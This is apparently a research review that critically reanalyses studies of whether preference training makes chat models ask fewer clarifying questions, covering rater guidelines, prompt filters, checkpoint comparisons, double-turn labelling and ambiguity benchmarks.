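In the largest test, 130 people tried both an assistant tuned to ask questions and plain Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. The first reply contained a clarifying question in 88% of conversations with the tuned assistant and 8% with plain Gemini. People found the tuned assistant more helpful and better suited to their situation, but showed no preference on efficiency or on which one they would use for a future topic. The tuned assistant also displayed its best answer so far in a separate column, so people were comparing an answer with questions to an answer without them, in different layouts.

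In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assigned 180 people to everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half got a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Those who answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), felt better understood, and did not find the questions much effort. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers had picked the best of several candidate questions for each one. Each participant also saw only one condition, so no one chose between a question and an answer.

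Both studies suggest that people accept good questions, and may like them, when the conversation goes on to an answer. Someone asking about a rash can say whether they have ever had chickenpox and get a better answer in return, but a rater reading that request in a preference dataset can do neither. Sayres and colleagues note that it is unclear how well raters' judgements match the preferences of the people who make the requests.

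User satisfaction is also a flawed measure of quality. Zheng and colleagues planted errors in two of the three recommendations each participant saw, such as a lock that would arrive after the user's deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, against 39% in the other group, and spent less time reading them. Participants accepted errors more often when the errors concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. People who rate a conversation at its end could therefore favor assistants that ask questions partly because the questions make them less careful.

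### What raters are told to reward

Rating guidelines can also count against questions, even if the rater has nothing against them. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI collected 221,866 comparisons for its chat model. Raters chose between two replies based on helpfulness and safety. The guidelines defined a helpful reply as one that fulfils every requirement of the prompt, gives accurate and valuable information, and is logically consistent and fluent. A clarifying question fulfils none of the requirements and gives no information, so a rater who followed the guidelines would have to choose almost any competent answer over it. The published criteria make no exception for requests that are too vague to fulfil. Other developers may give their raters different criteria, but they could easily arrive at a similar definition of helpfulness.

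Hou and colleagues did correct for one related bias, people's preference for longer, well-structured replies. They grouped the pairs by difference in length and, within each group, balanced the cases where the longer reply won with those where the shorter one did. Replies in their data averaged 268 tokens, far longer than a typical question, so the correction should remove at least the penalty on questions for being brief.

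Raters can also choose a question only if one of the two replies contains one. If models asked for clarification in 1% of replies, about 2% of pairs, or roughly 4,400 of the 221,866 comparisons, would contain one question and one answer. At a rate of 0.1%, about 440 would. The reward model would have few examples to learn from, whatever the raters thought.

### Ambiguous prompts that raters never see

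Hou and colleagues used a classifier to filter prompts before raters saw them. It judged whether the intention was clear, ambiguous or totally unclear, whether the wording was clear, guessable or incomprehensible, and whether a model could answer the prompt. Only answerable prompts with clear intention and wording were used to train the reward model and the chat model. Simple rules also removed prompts that were too short, because these often leave something out.

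One of the prompts rejected by the filter is "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree". Another only states that a gentleman attended a meeting in formal attire. Most people would respond to either by asking what the writer wanted. The filter therefore removes the prompts that most obviously call for a question. A developer could reasonably exclude them, because raters would struggle to compare answers to them.

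The filter is less thorough with requests that have a clear purpose but lack details. Hou and colleagues' example of a good prompt asks for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000, but doesn't mention the dates, the number of travellers or what they enjoy. It is underspecified by the definition used here, although a model can write a decent itinerary without asking. The raters therefore saw incomplete requests, but probably few that called for a question.

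Such a filter can train a model not to ask even if every rater judges well. Suppose raters compare a question with a direct answer in 1,000 pairs. In 700 pairs the request is clear, and raters choose the answer 90% of the time. In the other 300 the request is ambiguous, and they choose the question 80% of the time. A reward model trained on all 1,000 pairs could learn to favor questions when a request is ambiguous. If the filter removes the 300 ambiguous pairs, the reward model is trained only on pairs in which raters reject the question 90% of the time. If it then scores questions the same way on ambiguous requests, a language model that initially asked 10% of the time would, at β = 1, ask 1.2% of the time, even when raters would prefer a question.

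## Question rates before and after tuning: Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen

Whatever raters think of questions, training on their choices might barely change how often a model asks them, so researchers have to test the models themselves. Shaikh and colleagues, who counted the questions in UltraFeedback, also followed two open models through their training: Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and Llama 7B, an early model from Meta. The results are fairly good evidence that preference training makes models ask fewer follow-up questions, but poor evidence that it makes them less likely to ask what someone meant. Later papers cite the results for the broader claim that preference training makes models ask less.

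### Writing the next turn of a human conversation

Shaikh and colleagues sampled 100 two-person conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, one-to-one English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. One person in each conversation had the role of an expert. At each point where the expert spoke, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far, with an instruction such as to play a therapist, and had it write the expert's next message. The conversation so far never included the model's own earlier messages, so each message it wrote can be compared with what the human expert said at the same point.

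GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages for three "grounding acts", which people use to make sure they understand each other: clarifications, follow-up questions, and bare acknowledgements such as "I see". The table gives the share of messages from the human experts and from ChatGPT 3.5 that contained each kind of question.

| Conversations | Clarifications, human | Clarifications, ChatGPT 3.5 | Follow-ups, human | Follow-ups, ChatGPT 3.5 |
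|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% | 27.87% | 10.78% |
| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% | 12.04% | 11.56% |
| Persuasion | 0.28% | 0% | 8.18% | 1.66% |

GPT-4, tested only on emotional support, asked clarifying questions in 0.35% of its messages. The models asked them less often than people did, but people also asked them rarely, in about one message in thirty at most. In the English lessons, ChatGPT 3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

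Neither follow-ups nor clarifications match what this report calls a clarifying question. Under the "O.K." test, "When are you travelling?" is a follow-up because it sounds natural after "O.K." Follow-ups therefore include questions about a missing detail as well as questions that only keep a conversation going. Clarifications include restatements, in which a supporter repeats what the other person said and asks if that is right.

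The researchers also read 160 cases in which the human used a grounding act and the model did not. About 27% were follow-ups to find out more, 13% were follow-ups to keep the conversation going, and 8% were clarifications that resolved an ambiguity. A change in follow-up questions is therefore relevant here, though some follow-ups are unrelated to incomplete requests.

### Cohen's kappa: asking where a person asked

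A model could clarify as often as people do and still ask in all the wrong places. To detect this, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a human and a model each clarify in 30 of 1,000 messages, and both clarify in 10 of the same messages. They agree on 960 messages, the 10 where both clarify and the 950 where neither does. Two speakers who each clarified at random 3% of the time would agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.18% of messages. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.31. If both clarified in only one of the same messages, kappa would be about zero. A model that clarified in every message would also score zero. Shaikh and colleagues multiply kappa by 100, so 0.31 would appear as 31.

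Two good therapists may choose different moments to ask, so the researchers used agreement between therapists as a fairer target than a kappa of 100. They recruited people who worked as therapists or counsellors and had two of them independently write the next message for each of 50 conversations. Their kappa was 35.66 for follow-ups, 29.15 for acknowledgements and 48.45 for clarifications.

The clarification figure of 48.45 is based on only four clarifications in 100 messages, and the researchers warn that it may be inflated. The formula gives exactly 48.45 if one set of 50 messages contains three clarifications, the other contains one, and they coincide once. The human benchmark for clarifications therefore seems to depend on a single shared question.

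### Mistral 7B, checkpoint by checkpoint

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SFT for three passes over UltraChat. They saved ten checkpoints, copies of the model at evenly spaced points in training, and repeated the emotional support test on each one. They then took the checkpoint that agreed most closely with the humans and trained it further with DPO on UltraFeedback, saving another ten checkpoints.

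Kappa showed no trend during SFT for any of the three acts, but it fell for all of them during DPO. The correlation between training steps and kappa was −0.78 for clarifications, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgements, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline.

The difference between the two stages looks like good evidence against preference training, but there are several reasons to be careful:

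- The SFT result compares early SFT with late SFT. There was no test of Mistral before any tuning, so a large change in the first tenth of SFT would not have shown up.
- The DPO run started from the best of ten noisy checkpoints. Part of that checkpoint's high kappa was probably luck, so the next few would tend to look worse even if DPO did nothing. This could explain an early drop, though not a steady decline.
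- Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. A quantity that merely drifts during training can correlate strongly with the number of steps.
- A correlation measures how consistent a decline is, not how large it is.

The correlations also concern kappa and not how often the model asked. The finished models give a different picture of that.

| Emotional support, Mistral 7B | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
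|---|---|---|
| Follow-up rate | 20.03% | 15.99% |
| Follow-up kappa | 18.48 | 15.25 |
| Acknowledgement rate | 12.08% | 19.11% |
| Acknowledgement kappa | 26.92 | 19.33 |
| Clarification rate | 0.47% | 0.93% |
| Clarification kappa | 12.39 | 9.79 |

The clarification rate roughly doubled, but the 95% intervals (±0.5 and ±0.8 points) overlap so much that the safest reading is no detectable change. Follow-up questions fell by a fifth, and their intervals overlap slightly too. Acknowledgements rose by more than half, so the three grounding acts together rose from 32.6% to 36.0% of messages. According to the paper's abstract, training on preference data reduces grounding acts, but in these finished models it reduced only follow-ups.

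### How few questions there were

The published clarification rates are all close to multiples of 0.117%, which suggests a sample of about 857 messages. In a sample of that size, the human supporters clarified about 26 times, and kappa can be used to estimate how many of a model's clarifications coincided with a human one. The last two columns below are reconstructed this way, not published, but they reproduce each kappa to within a point.

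| Model | Clarification rate | Kappa | Clarifications (approx.) | Coinciding with a human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.12% | −0.22 | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35% | −0.61 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral after SFT | 0.47% | 12.39 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral after SFT and DPO | 0.93% | 9.79 | 8 | 2 |

After SFT, Mistral asked four clarifying questions, two of them where the human supporter had also asked one. After DPO it asked eight, and again two matched. Its kappa was lower after DPO because it asked four more questions at points where the human had not. A lower clarification kappa is therefore not evidence that a model asks fewer questions.

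With counts this small, one more or one fewer match moves kappa by about six points, twice the gap between the two models. Labelling errors matter too. GPT-4's clarification labels scored 0.75 out of 1 on the emotional support test set, which contained only five clarifications. If GPT-4 wrongly marked half a percent of messages as clarifications, it would add about four false ones, as many as Mistral produced after SFT.

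### Llama 7B, trained on human feedback

UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, so Shaikh and colleagues also tested models trained on human feedback. They used Archangel, a suite of models that other researchers released for comparing preference training methods. It includes Llama 7B untuned, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO or PPO. The training data combine OpenAssistant, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and preferences drawn from Reddit. The table shows the rate for each act, with kappa in brackets.

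| Emotional support | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.87% | 12.89% | 3.05% |
| Llama 7B, untuned | 15.59% (18.23) | 15.28% (22.77) | 3.01% (14.47) |
| After SFT | 15.21% (19.12) | 16.73% (28.56) | 2.24% (14.44) |
| After SFT and DPO | 11.21% (12.13) | 16.11% (18.23) | 2.11% (5.19) |
| After SFT and PPO | 12.12% (13.24) | 14.05% (19.54) | 2.58% (6.52) |

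Shaikh and colleagues report that PPO lowered the rate of grounding acts by an average of 7.0% compared with SFT alone. That average combines a 20% fall in follow-ups and a 16% fall in acknowledgements with a 15% rise in clarifications. They also report decreases with every preference training method they used, which is true of the average but not of clarifications under PPO. DPO lowered the clarification rate by 0.13 points, which would be one question in a sample of about 857 messages. The largest fall in clarifications, 0.77 points, came during SFT, before any preference training, and is only about seven questions. Shaikh and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these models.

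The change in follow-up rates fits the usual explanation. SFT left the rate almost unchanged, and both preference training methods reduced it. The fall from 15.21% to 11.21% under DPO multiplies the odds of a follow-up by about 0.70. According to the formula for the ideal tuned model, at β = 1, raters would produce this change if they preferred the reply without a follow-up in 59% of pairs. This bias is close to the mild one in UltraFeedback, so a slight dislike of follow-ups among raters would be enough to explain the fall.

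Kappa for clarifications fell by more than half under both methods, the largest relative change in the table. But if the sample size was unchanged, the number of clarifications that coincided with a human one fell only from four to about two.

The untuned model is a useful reference point because base models continue transcripts. It asked for clarification almost exactly as often as the human supporters, although mostly in different places. After preference training on human feedback, Llama still asked for clarification in 2.1% to 2.6% of its messages, at least six times as often as GPT-4, so this kind of training did not produce a model that almost never asks.

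### Prompts that make models ask

A prompt might be enough to fix a model that can ask clarifying questions but doesn't. Shaikh and colleagues told ChatGPT 3.5 to ask clarifying questions when something was ambiguous, use follow-ups, and show empathy through acknowledgements, "like a trained therapist" and without overdoing it. Follow-ups rose from 10.76% to 42.32% of messages, well above the human supporters' 27.87%. The kappa for follow-ups also rose, from 12.47 to 26.41, so they were better placed, though too frequent.

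With prompting, clarifications rose from 0% to 1.16%, and their kappa went from 0 to −1.65, which Shaikh and colleagues call significantly worse than chance. The rise amounts to about ten questions, none of which coincided with a human one. But humans clarified in only 3% of messages, so ten questions placed at random would have nearly a three-in-four chance of matching no human clarification. The prompted clarifications were badly placed, but there are too few to show that they were worse than random.

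In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a test called VagueBench from 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. They rewrote each request in two vaguer forms, one that hides what the user wants done and one that also removes details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". On the vaguer versions, seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in under 11% of cases.

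They then gave one of the seven models, Qwen3.5-27B, a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The table shows how often its first reply was a question before and after further SFT on example dialogues chosen for how well their questions recovered the missing information.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Complete request | Goal hidden | Goal and details hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
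| With a prompt to ask | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| After SFT on selected dialogues | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% |

With the prompt, the model asked about complete requests slightly more often than about requests with a hidden goal. The prompt made the model more willing to ask but hardly better at judging when to ask. SFT on suitable examples did teach it to tell the two kinds of request apart, so SFT data can greatly change a model's asking rate without any rater comparing replies.

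Zhang, Bao and colleagues take the prompt's effect as confirmation that the ability to ask is in the pretrained weights and that later training suppresses it. But they did not test the base model, so, as with the prompted GPT-4, we can't tell from the result which stage of training, if any, made the model stop asking.

### OLMo 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 on Reddit posts

In the 2025 workshop paper *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, Jung, Mun and colleagues tested base versions of much newer models than Llama 7B. They collected 3,564 posts from the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions and had models reply to each one. OpenAI's o3 identified the questions and sorted them by purpose, such as requesting information, seeking confirmation, making an offer, or making a rhetorical point. Its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 136 questions (kappa 0.78, or 78 on the scale used above).

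After tuning, OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B asked fewer questions that sought information or confirmation, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick asked more. Rhetorical questions and offers became more common in Qwen and Llama. In OLMo, offers became rarer and the rate of rhetorical questions did not change significantly. Jung and colleagues conclude that the effect of tuning depends on the model and on the type of question.

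Most of these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because a base model and a finished chat model differ by every stage of tuning. For OLMo, Jung and colleagues also tested the version after SFT and before preference training. They report that the base model asked more questions than the SFT or instruction-tuned versions, so at least part of OLMo's decline came before preference training.

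Their way of counting could also make a tuned model appear to request information less often when it doesn't. When a reply contains several questions, each gets an equal share of one point. Suppose 20 of a base model's 100 replies contain one request for information and no other questions, which gives a score of 20%. If the tuned model makes the same 20 requests but adds a rhetorical question to each of those replies, the score drops to 10%. Qwen's tuned version did use more rhetorical questions, so this may explain part of its decline. It can't easily explain OLMo's, because OLMo's rhetorical questions did not increase.

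The questions are often not clarifying ones. One post asks why some people eat straight from the container instead of using a plate, which can be answered without more information. Jung and colleagues found that the models' requests for information often came at the end of a long reply and followed a template, such as "Would you like to know more about…?" The rise in Llama 4's question rate after tuning could be mostly such closing offers, which users can ignore and which don't prevent a wrong guess.

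The base model is also an imperfect baseline. One sample reply, labeled only "OLMo" and apparently from the base model, opens with "Assistant:" and ends by asking whether any of its reasons resonate with the user. The model's training text probably included chatbot transcripts, in which case some of its questions imitate those of other, tuned models.

Prompting had an effect similar to that in VagueBench. When Jung and colleagues invited the models to ask questions if necessary, requests for information rose above the human level by as much as 85 percentage points. None of their three prompts consistently brought the mix of questions closer to that of human commenters.

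### Further comparisons across training stages

Tülu 3, the open recipe that Lambert describes, allows a finer comparison because its developers released the model after each stage. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared these versions with the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured abstention, meaning any reply that avoids a definitive answer, whether it asks a question, adds a caveat or admits ignorance. One of their examples is how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight.

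Tuning made the model abstain more often on unanswerable questions overall, but not on problems that lacked key details. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. Models tuned for long step-by-step reasoning also abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention as a whole, so the results don't show which kind changed, but they fit the suspicion that training on checkable answers also discourages clarifying questions.

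*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of people using chat assistants and found that the assistants rarely started a clarification. In conversations between two people about bookings and travel, both sides clarified at similar rates. So the gap that Shaikh and colleagues found in simulated messages also exists in ordinary use, but the logs come from finished models and cannot be used to identify its cause.

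*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used the same booking conversations to test models in the role of the user. Base models followed the human sequence of moves, such as requesting or informing, more closely than instruction-tuned models did. Tuned models also put about three to seven times as many preferences into each message as people or base models did. In studies that use simulated users, a tuned model may therefore leave out much less information than a person would.

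### How far preference training reduces asking

Preference training reduced follow-up questions fairly consistently, by about a fifth in Mistral and by a fifth to a quarter in Llama 7B. The reduction appeared with both AI and human feedback and with two training methods. Some of these questions are about missing details, so preference training probably reduces clarifying questions of that kind. However, the measurements come from two small 2023 models, in conversations where the user wanted emotional support rather than an answer.

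For clarifications in the narrower sense, any measured fall in the rate could be noise. The rate rose after preference training in two of the three comparisons (Mistral with DPO and Llama with PPO) and fell by about one question in the third. Kappa fell more consistently, but that fall concerns where the questions occur, and it depends on only a handful of matches.

The size of the effect is also a problem for the usual explanation. Going from the human rate of 3.05% to GPT-4's 0.35% means multiplying the odds of a clarification by about 0.11. DPO's effect on Llama's follow-ups, a multiplier of 0.70, would have to be repeated about six times to produce that drop. This is possible, since commercial developers do repeat preference training, with more data than the Archangel models had. But Mistral's rate had already fallen to 0.47% after SFT on synthetic conversations, before any rater had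 compared its replies. A model can therefore have a very low clarification rate without preference training, and OLMo's decline at the SFT stage is consistent with this.

A better experiment would give the same underspecified requests to one model after each stage of its tuning and count only the questions it needed to ask to answer well. Detecting a fall in the question rate from 2% to 1%, with 80% probability at the usual significance threshold, would take about 2,300 replies from each version of the model. That is nearly three times the 857 or so that Shaikh and colleagues seem to have had in the emotional support test. Fewer would be enough if the starting rate were higher. For example, the 500 vague requests in VagueBench would be enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5%. The staged versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 already exist, so nobody would have to train a new model.

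## Changing the labels: preferences judged after the user has replied

If models guess because raters judge one reply at a time, labels that take the rest of the conversation into account should make models ask more often. Zhang and colleagues tried such labels on three open models. All three asked more clarifying questions after preference training, and one went from asking on about 12% of queries to about 56%. Preference training can therefore increase asking as well as reduce it. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether ordinary ratings made deployed models reluctant to ask, because it did not include the comparison that could show this.

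### The football request, labelled twice

The method is called double-turn labelling, because a question gets its score only after the user has responded and the model has had a second turn. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it on a conference poster with the football request. Three people send the request, two meaning soccer and one meaning American football. Of the four candidate replies, A names Cristiano Ronaldo, B names Joe Burrow, C asks whether the user means soccer or American football, and D asks whether the user has a specific time period in mind.

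Under single-turn labelling, each person votes for the reply that already contains the answer they expected. Double-turn labelling takes longer:

1. The model puts its question to each user.
2. Each user responds according to what they meant.
3. The model answers each user separately.
4. The question's score is the share of users who got the answer they expected. A direct answer gets a score on the same scale, without the extra exchange.
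5. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

| Reply | Single-turn votes | Users satisfied in the end |
|---|---|---|
| A: names Ronaldo | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| B: names Burrow | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| C: asks which sport | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| D: asks about the time period | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Single-turn labelling picks A and double-turn labelling picks C. The user answers D's question with "currently", which doesn't reveal the sport, and the model then names Ronaldo anyway. D therefore satisfies the same two soccer fans as A, and the tie rule ranks A's direct guess above D's unhelpful question.

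The votes are hypothetical. The single-turn column assumes that raters give a question no credit. The usual explanation depends on that assumption, which still needs evidence.

### From votes to training labels

For training, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three people with simulated users. They took real Google queries that several annotators had answered and created one simulated user for each different answer. Each simulated user is a language model that sees the query, the clarifying question and the answer this user expects, and writes a response to the question. The final answer has to match the expected one exactly.

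The labels don't account for how common each reading is, because each different answer gets one simulated user. Suppose 95% of the people who ask about football players mean soccer. Naming Ronaldo would satisfy 95% of them, but it satisfies only one of the two simulated users and scores 50%, while asking which sport scores 100%. With the illustrative values used earlier (0.2 for a wrong answer, 0.15 subtracted for asking a question), guessing would be worth 0.96 to real users and asking 0.85, but the label would still favour asking.

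The labels also give almost no weight to the user's effort, which counts only to break ties. A question that satisfied one more user in twenty would win, even though the other nineteen gained nothing by answering it.

Exact matching also treats the same answer in different units as different answers. Some annotators gave the weight of a 2004 Chevy Cavalier in kilograms and others in pounds, which makes two simulated users with different expected answers. A question about units would then beat a direct answer that most people could use. Because of all three features, the labels probably rate questions more highly than real users would.

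A question's score also depends on how well the model uses the user's reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that SFT quickly improved a model's decisions about when to ask, but that its final answers remained much less accurate, even when it had made the right decision. A good question can thus get a low score because the model later answers badly. This is reasonable if the aim is to help the user, since a question is of little use to someone who then gets a wrong answer, but the labels do not measure the quality of the question alone.

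### Asking rates before and after DPO

Zhang and colleagues used the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, because the chat versions had already been tuned on the questions. They first ran SFT on roughly 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4 and 18,000 direct answers, then DPO on the double-turn labels. They built the training pairs for each query from six candidate questions and one direct answer.

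The test set was AmbigQA, with 1,960 questions. Of these, 788 have one answer and 1,172 are ambiguous, averaging 3.7 answers each. The asking rates below follow from the average number of turns per question.

| Model | Asking rate after SFT | Asking rate after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 57% |
| Gemma 7B | 43% | 61% |

The odds of asking rose about ninefold in Llama 2 and doubled in the other two models. DPO with ordinary labels, however, reduced follow-up questions in the models that Shaikh and colleagues tested. Since DPO only makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely, the direction of the change must come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly by training the same model on the same pairs with single-turn labels.

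The ninefold rise in Llama 2 could come from a fairly modest change in what the model had learned. The models always chose the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so a small change in probability can switch a model from never asking about a given query to always asking about it.

The models had also been trained extensively to ask questions before DPO began. An ordinary chat model would produce few questions for raters to compare, as probably happened with the ChatGLM data. Zhang and colleagues avoided this shortage by generating candidate questions with a separate model trained only to ask. Every query then had six pairs of a question and an answer, even if the model in training rarely asked. Double-turn labels might help much less when a developer collects comparisons in the usual way.

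All three models went through SFT on the same examples, but afterwards Llama 2 asked clarifying questions on about 12% of queries and Gemma on about 43%. So how often a model asks depends on the base model as well as on the example replies and the ratings.

### The Starling comparison

Zhang and colleagues used a public reward model called Starling to compare their labels with the usual kind. Starling is a version of Llama 2 Chat that Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained on GPT-4's preferences to score one reply at a time (*Starling-RM-7B-alpha*). The training data contained 183,000 prompts with seven replies each, or 3.8 million pairs of replies, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

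The comparison involved models that always asked a clarifying question. One group had only SFT, another had DPO with Starling's labels, and the third had DPO with double-turn labels. Zhang and colleagues scored them by F1, which measures how well the set of answers a model gives matches the set the annotators expected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the expected answers that it gave. A model that answers the football request with "Ronaldo" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. If it asks which sport and then answers both users correctly, its F1 is 1. If it asks and then answers only one of them correctly, its F1 is 0.5, which is lower than if it had guessed.

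| Policy and training | Llama 2 | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, SFT | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.248 |
| Always asks, SFT | 0.259 | 0.288 | 0.315 |
| Always asks, DPO with Starling's labels | 0.283 | 0.295 | 0.309 |
| Always asks, DPO with double-turn labels | 0.328 | 0.339 | 0.365 |
| Asks or answers, DPO with double-turn labels | 0.243 | 0.246 | 0.291 |

Gemma's direct-answer scores match Llama 2's to three decimal places, even when split into ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so one set was probably copied by mistake. Every model scored 0.044 to 0.056 higher with double-turn labels than with Starling's. Starling's labels raised Llama 2's score a little, hardly changed Gemma's and slightly lowered Llama 3's.

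Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to identify useful clarifying questions with single-turn annotation. Their results support this to some extent, but the claim is about which question to ask, not whether to ask one. Starling only ranked questions against other questions, and every model it helped to train asked a clarifying question for every query. The study therefore did not test whether Starling's scores would make a model ask less often, and its explanation for why models rarely ask remains speculation.

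The two kinds of label differ in the information they use as well as in the number of turns. Double-turn labels are made by checking against the annotators' answers, which Starling isn't given. A general scorer of chat replies would probably do worse than one given the right answers, even if both judged the same number of turns. To isolate the effect of the later turns, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to use Starling to score the conversation after the second answer.

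Starling can score any reply, so adding direct answers to its pairs would have been simple. But the result would have been hard to apply to chat models, because the direct answers in this study are only a few words long. Zhu and colleagues warn that their model probably scores longer replies higher, so it might have scored the questions above the answers. The same bias would favour the answer in a real chat, where answers can be much longer. For example, GPT-4's reply to the football request was 104 words long.

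Two small results come closer to the missing comparison. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had an AI judge score single replies to underspecified prompts. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94. They also found six prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge compares chat models, where one model had asked for clarification and others had answered. The judge ranked the question as the loser in five. Both results suggest that an AI judge that sees one reply marks questions down, but the first compares questions only with replies that cover several readings, and the second has only six cases, picked from the prompts most likely to divide raters.

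### Hints from the simulated users

Asking improved F1 on clear questions as well as ambiguous ones. On clear questions, Llama 2 scored 0.254 when it always answered and 0.383 when it was trained on double-turn labels and always asked. The gain is odd because clear questions need no clarification. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general.

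Some of their examples suggest a simpler reason, which is that the simulated user can give away the answer. One query asks when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out. The direct-answer model said March 2010, which is wrong. The model that asks questions asked whether the user meant the film released in 2013 or the one released in 2022, although there is only one. The simulated user knew the expected answer and chose 2013, which someone asking when a film came out usually couldn't do. The model then gave the right date, 7 August 2013.

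GPT-4 played the users in the test. It was told not to reveal the expected answer, and the researchers threw out any response that contained the full answer, but partial hints could still get through. The simulated users in training also saw the expected answer, so hints may have raised the scores of some questions in the labels too. It is hard to say by how much, but the gain on clear questions is about as large as the gain on ambiguous ones (0.168 to 0.282), and hints could explain a good part of it.

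The simulated users also never left the conversation, and they answered every question that had a possible answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human annotators could do the labelling instead, but expect this to be costly and unreliable. Many of the queries concern niche topics, and an annotator who knows little about a topic would struggle to answer questions about it.

A chat assistant needs one model that both asks and answers, but here a second model gave the final answers. When the researchers merged the two models, Llama 2's F1 on ambiguous questions fell from 0.282 to 0.250, just below the 0.257 of the Starling version with separate models.

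### Asking about clear queries too

*Let Me Clarify* describes the study as training a model to ask targeted questions "only when necessary", but the models that could choose between asking and answering did little better than random at telling ambiguous queries from clear ones. On Llama 2, their accuracy was 53.7%, against 52.1% for a baseline that asked equally often but at random. The figures were 54.0% against 51.1% on Llama 3 and 54.3% against 52.1% on Gemma. With 1,960 questions, the gain on Llama 2 could easily be chance.

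Together with the asking rates, these accuracies imply that Llama 2 asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous queries and 53% of the clear ones. The gap is also about five percentage points for the other two models. A model that asked about every query would have been about 60% accurate, because 60% of the test queries are ambiguous.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as ambiguous. AmbigQA's annotators marked "When did the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb?" as ambiguous because the answer could be a date, 29 August 1949, or a time, 7:00 a.m. Few people would want to be asked which they meant. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best language-model method reached only 58% on a similar task. The task seems to be easier when details are left out on purpose, as in VagueBench, where SFT alone taught Qwen to tell vague requests from complete ones.

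The models did better on a second measure, which treats a direct answer as the right choice only if the query is clear and the model's own answer is correct. Llama 2 made the right choice 61.9% of the time, against 55.4% for the random baseline. The labels would explain this result. Only about 10% of the training queries had more than one annotated answer, so most had a single simulated user. With one user, a question can be preferred to a direct answer only when the direct answer is wrong and the answer after the question is right. For most queries, then, the labels reward asking when the model would otherwise be wrong, whether or not the user left anything out. A model trained on them could well learn to ask which *Sea of Monsters* film the user means because it would get the release date wrong.

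## Chat models that recognise ambiguity but answer anyway

A chat model that answers an ambiguous question without asking for clarification may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have been able to detect it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie argue that finished chat models mostly do the latter, which they call "knowing but not showing". Their results do contain a gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. But the models' ability to recognise ambiguity is much weaker than it appears from the headline figures, and the test may have discouraged questions.

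### Ten models, two tasks and a judge

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used to test their trained models. Of these, 425 have one reading and 575 have several. Ten models first answered the questions. In a separate task, a prompt explained what makes a question ambiguous and asked each model whether each question was ambiguous. A judge model, GPT-5 nano, then checked each reply from the answering task for an answer, a refusal and a clarifying question. The table shows how often each model called a question ambiguous and asked a clarifying question in the two separate tasks.

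| Model | Flagged, ambiguous questions | Flagged, clear questions | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
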